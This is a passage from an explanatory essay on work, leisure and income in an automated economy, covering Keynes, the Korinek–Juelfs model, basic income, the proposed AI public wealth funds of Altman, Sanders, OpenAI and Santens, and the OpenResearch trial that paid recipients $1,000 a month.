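| 25 | 0 | 20 | 0.88 |

With this utility function, a person with no other income and no subsistence need works as much after an eightfold wage rise as before. The rise makes them richer, which encourages them to take time off, but each hour off also costs them eight times as much in lost wages, and the two effects cancel. Non-labour income reduces work because it makes people richer without making leisure more expensive. It raises the reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a person chooses to work. In this example the reservation wage is 1.5 times non-labour income, so someone with a non-labour income of 50 would refuse any wage below 75.

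If consumption and leisure are stronger complements, so that extra consumption is a poorer replacement for lost leisure, higher pay alone can shorten hours and bring the result closer to Keynes's. With utility of −1/c − 0.0225/leisure, the same eightfold rise in pay cuts work from 0.40 to 0.19. With the historical ratio that Andreescu and colleagues estimated, work would fall to about 0.29. Keynes could therefore be right about growth but wrong about hours if he misjudged how people weigh goods against time.

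The last two rows of the table show what falling wages could do to people who own nothing. When the wage drops from 100 to 25, they work much more to cover their subsistence need. If the wage falls below 20, they cannot survive even by working all the time. Someone with a large income from capital would have stopped working long before the wage fell that far. Continued paid work could therefore mean that people cannot afford to stop.

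### Work for its own sake

People also work for company, structure and a sense of purpose. Korinek and Juelfs add this to their model as a benefit that grows with hours worked. If a person's enjoyment from the first hour of work is worth more than the leisure it replaces, they should do some work however rich society becomes, even if their productivity is zero and the work is useless to anyone else.

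This is close to Keynes's "old Adam", but Keynes thought everybody would need some work, whereas in the model the need varies from person to person. Korinek and Juelfs suspect that most people would not have it. They cite a 2022 Gallup report in which nearly 85 per cent of employees worldwide, and 65 per cent in the United States, were not engaged at work or were actively disengaged. They infer that such workers would accept less than their current wage as compensation for giving up their jobs. A survey of engagement is weak evidence for this, since a bored employee may still value colleagues and a reason to get up in the morning.

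Korinek and Juelfs cite a survey of studies by Jennie Brand, who found that losing a job damages people's health, families and social lives, and even their children's education. Yet retirement, on average, makes people happier. Korinek and Juelfs think this is partly because retired people, and everyone around them, believe they have earned their rest. They suggest that governments could describe the end of work in the same way, as a retirement for humanity after it has accomplished its economic mission. But a 25-year-old who has never had a job might find it harder than a retiree to feel that the rest was deserved.

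Korinek and Juelfs share some of Keynes's fear of purposelessness. They describe a person who chooses to let the days pass in loneliness but would be happier in a job with a regular schedule and companionship. People who misjudge their own interests like this would stop working too soon, so the model allows for a subsidy to keep them in work. In the long run, they would prefer society to find other sources of companionship and purpose, and they think it may take a new generation to embrace life without work. Keynes expected the adjustment to be harder, because people would have only a few decades to shed habits bred into them over countless generations.

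Even if people keep working because they enjoy it, employers may not pay them. No business gains by paying someone who produces nothing, so such work would be closer to a hobby, and the person doing it would need another source of income.

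## The case for basic income and public wealth funds

The best-known proposal for an income that does not depend on work combines regular cash payments with shares in companies. Altman (2021) set it out in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, four years before his remarks about unlimited wants.

### Altman's American Equity Fund

Altman expects AI to do more and more of the work people now do. The price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero, power would move from labour to capital, and without new policies most people would end up worse off. He also expects new jobs, but thinks many of them will create little economic value in today's sense. He therefore wants governments to tax companies and land instead of labour.

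His American Equity Fund would collect two taxes a year. Companies above a certain valuation would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 per cent of its value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an annual payment, partly in cash and partly in shares, to use as they liked. The law would stop people from selling future payments or borrowing against them. The full tax rates would apply only after GDP had grown by 50 per cent.

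Altman had made a looser proposal in *American Equity* in 2017. Every adult citizen would receive a share of GDP, starting at a few hundred dollars a year. Once GDP per person had doubled, the payments would total 10 to 20 per cent of GDP. He said little about funding beyond suggesting that governments tax capital and labour at the same rates.

Altman does not mention Keynes in either piece, so any link to Keynes comes from readers. In 2021 he credits the land tax to Henry George, a nineteenth-century American political economist, and his political model is Franklin Roosevelt, who created a social safety net during the Depression. Altman and Keynes share a faith in compound growth, but Altman addresses who gets the income, a question Keynes left open.

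### Checking the dividend

Altman starts with American companies worth $50tn and private land worth $30tn. He assumes that both double in value within ten years, to $160tn, and that the new taxes reduce this by 15 per cent, to $136tn. Taxing that at 2.5 per cent raises $3.4tn, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults (Altman says $13,500). This estimate is somewhat high, because it includes companies too small to owe the tax. About $8,500 of each payment would arrive as shares, which anyone short of money would have to sell.

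A fall of only 15 per cent in asset values looks too small. If a plot of land earns $5,000 a year in rent and buyers want a 5 per cent return, it sells for $100,000. If the owner must also pay a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of the price, buyers need 7.5 per cent before tax, and the price falls by a third, to about $66,700. It falls further if buyers expect rents to grow, because they were already accepting a lower rent relative to the price. The same applies to shareholders whose stake shrinks by 2.5 per cent a year. If asset values fell by a third, Altman's dividend would be about $10,700. For the fall to be only 15 per cent, buyers would have to want a return of about 14 per cent a year.

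Altman raises several practical problems himself. Companies might move abroad, so he suggests taxing them according to how much of their revenue comes from America. Land is hard to value separately from the buildings on it, so he would let local governments assess it and require them to revalue a whole district if sale prices differed too much from their estimates. He thinks a larger problem, for which he offers no solution, is that companies would have a reason to pay out cash instead of reinvesting it. A company worth $100bn that paid $20bn to its shareholders would cut that year's tax by $500m.

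Altman's title refers to Moore's law, the observation that chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. He asks readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. A fixed income would then buy eight times as much after six years, which is the most Keynes expected from a century of growth. But a worker whose pay halved as quickly as prices would gain nothing, and Altman expects the price of many kinds of labour to collapse.

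Some goods would also stay scarce. If a household spends 40 per cent of its income on things that never get cheaper, and everything else halves in price every two years, its income buys only 2.1 times as much after six years. However far those prices fall, it can never buy more than 2.5 times as much. Altman acknowledges that American housing, healthcare and higher education have become more expensive, and that redistribution alone will not work if their costs continue to soar. For housing, he imagines robots building a cheap house "on land you already own". But his dividend calculation assumes that land doubles in price, which would hurt people who don't own any.

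The tax might also capture only a small part of the income in a fully automated economy. If capital earns 10 per cent a year, a tax of 2.5 per cent of its value takes a quarter of that income. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital earns 40 per cent a year after depreciation once machines can do everything, so the same tax would take only a sixteenth. Handing out shares would help more if people kept them, since the original shareholders' stake in each company would halve in about 27 years. But people without wages would find it hardest to keep their shares.

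### A basic income that starts small

Korinek and Juelfs cite Altman's fund as a way to spread the risks of technological change, but they propose that governments introduce a UBI now at a modest level. For now, they think benefits aimed at people in need work better. When they wrote in 2022, paying every American $1,000 a month would have taken almost all of the federal government's revenue.

If labour became redundant, the case for limiting benefits to people in need would weaken. Most people would need support, so excluding the rest would save little, and income from capital is much harder to measure than wages. A payment to everyone also avoids the stigma of a means test.

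Korinek and Juelfs would index the UBI to the non-labour part of national income. Suppose labour receives two-thirds of income today and the UBI is $100 a month. If output rises eightfold and the labour share stays the same, both the payment and wages rise eightfold, taking the payment to $800. If output rises eightfold but the labour share falls to a tenth of income, non-labour income rises 21.6-fold and the payment reaches $2,160. The payment therefore grows most when wages lag furthest behind output, and nobody has to predict when that will happen. It could still be too small if it started from a very low level.

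Korinek and Juelfs cite Kai-Fu Lee and Daniel Susskind among writers who would make a UBI conditional on contributing to the social good, for example through public works. Korinek and Juelfs reply that people disagree about which work benefits society, and that a work requirement lets some impose their views on others. They also do not think it is wasteful for someone to quit a job after receiving a UBI, because that person was working only out of financial need.

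They add that unconditional payments can help people who keep their jobs, because employers have to offer better pay or conditions when others work less. As with shorter hours, this would not help if the cost of using machines instead of workers determined the wage.

To fund the payments, Korinek and Juelfs favour taxes on land, whose supply does not shrink when governments tax it, and on harmful activities such as pollution. They would also tax the winners from technological change on their unexpected gains. Since the winners did not invest in anticipation of those gains, the tax should not discourage investment. A surprise tax works better than a standing policy, because investors who expect the tax will take it into account.

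Korinek and Juelfs say a basic income should ideally go to everyone in the world. They estimate that even $100 a year each would cost $790bn, slightly more than the ten most profitable companies together earned in 2021. No institution can currently raise that much across borders, and plans such as Altman's would leave people in poorer countries with nothing.

### Public ownership plans in 2026

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a half stake in the largest American AI companies. According to its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200m in annual AI-related receipts would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent of their equity. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and use its votes to block decisions that harm the public. Companies with other businesses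 would have to separate them from their AI operations.

According to the summary, the fund would be worth $7tn, and a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. That is correct, but payments of $1,000 would use almost the entire dividend, which would be $350bn, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people. The bill also lists healthcare, education and housing as uses for the money, and any money spent on them would reduce the cash payments.

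The bill follows a proposal by two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They argue that governments can collect taxes in shares, citing a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. They want the shares to give the public votes as well as income. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Critics quoted by The Center Square warn that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them offshore, though the bill includes rules against moving abroad to avoid the tax.

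OpenAI had also proposed a public wealth fund in April, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes the company's ideas as "early and exploratory". The fund could invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, according to a passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI leaves it to policymakers and AI companies to decide where the initial money would come from. The document also calls for a four-day week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

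In *How Do We Pay for Universal Basic Income?*, the basic-income advocate Scott Santens proposes that companies with more than $100m in revenue or equity value issue new shares worth 1.5 per cent of their value every year. Instead of keeping the shares in a permanent fund, the government would sell them gradually over the year and pay out the proceeds in the next. Santens estimates that this would raise $1.44tn a year, enough to pay each citizen and legal permanent resident, including children, about $365 a month.

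| Plan | Funding | Who would own the shares | Yearly payment per person | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2.5% a year of large companies' and land value | Citizens, after distribution | $13,600 per adult, after ten years | 2021 essay |
| Sanders | 50% of large AI companies' equity, once | A federal fund, with votes | Up to about $1,020 | Bill introduced in June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Undecided | A public fund | Unspecified | Company proposal |
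| Santens | 1.5% a year of companies' value | Private buyers, after sale | About $4,380 | Blog proposal |

None of these payments would replace an ordinary American wage at first. Of the three proposals that give figures, Sanders's would pay the least, even though he would take by far the largest stake, because he would tax only AI companies and pay out only 5 per cent of the fund each year. His fund would grow with those companies, but if competition made AI cheap, much of the gain might go to the businesses that use it or to the owners of land and minerals. Altman's taxes would reach more of those who gained.

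The plans also differ over political control. Santens argues that a government with shares in companies it regulates is both shareholder and regulator, and that a later administration could use the shares to reward friends and punish enemies. Selling the shares avoids this, but it leaves the public with no lasting asset, and the payments would end soon after a government repealed the tax. Santens also says that nobody can escape dilution by moving abroad. That is true of shareholders, but the company itself could still try to leave.

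Public ownership can also change what voters want. The Economist's *A radical idea for reducing inequality deserves more attention* warns that people who receive dividends may become more tolerant of lay-offs and monopolies, because both can raise profits. While people still earn most of their income from work, a small dividend seems unlikely to outweigh the threat of losing a job. The danger grows as wages shrink and dividends make up more of people's income.

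President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, although as of early June there was no legal mechanism for them (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). By July Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their equity to a US fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A stake that size would pay each American about $100 a year, at the valuations behind Sanders's bill and with the same 5 per cent payout. Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that companies could offer such stakes in return for lighter regulation, and that a later government could undo the deal.

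In 2025, Congress enacted a much smaller program, under which the Treasury puts $1,000 into a private investment account, known as a Trump Account, for each eligible American child born from 2025 to 2028.

### Basic income as an answer to Keynes

Sanders's summary and Santens do not mention Keynes either. The writers who make the connection explicit began with his essay or his idea of technological unemployment.

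Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, and his son Edward, a philosopher, see basic income as a way to fulfil Keynes's hopes. In *How Much Is Enough?* (2012), they argue that rich countries already produce enough for a good life, but that capitalism keeps increasing people's wants and many workers cannot freely choose their hours. A basic income would give people without wealth more freedom to work less, which the Skidelskys consider part of its purpose and critics often consider a drawback.

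Susskind thinks growth alone will not deliver the future Keynes imagined. In *A World Without Work* (2020) he argues that as technology solves the problem of producing enough, the main problem becomes how to share it, because the labour market can no longer distribute it. He wants a basic income that requires recipients to contribute to their communities in ways other than paid work. He worries that without this requirement, society would split between people who pay in and people who only receive.

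The two books are compatible on the economics, since a society can produce enough and still share it badly. They differ more on what people owe each other once their labour is no longer needed. Keynes's "old Adam" partly supports Susskind, since it implies that most people would want something useful to do. But if they want to do it, they might not need to be required to.

### What people did with $1,000 a month

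A trial that Altman helped to fund offers some evidence on whether people would use a basic income to work less. The non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month.

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues report that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Leisure increased more than any other use of recipients' time. Keynes expected working hours to fall, but these reductions are much smaller than the fall to a fifteen-hour week he predicted.

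The trial is probably weak evidence of how people would respond to a permanent income after full automation. Recipients knew the money would stop, so anyone who quit a job would need to find another within three years. They also gave up normal wages for every hour they didn't work. If wages had collapsed, many more of them might have stopped working with the same $1,000.

There were also too few recipients to change wages or customs around them. Most of their friends and neighbours still went to work, so recipients who took a weekday off could be lonely. Because their incomes were low, many probably still had absolute needs to meet, so Keynes would not yet have expected them to lose interest in earning more.
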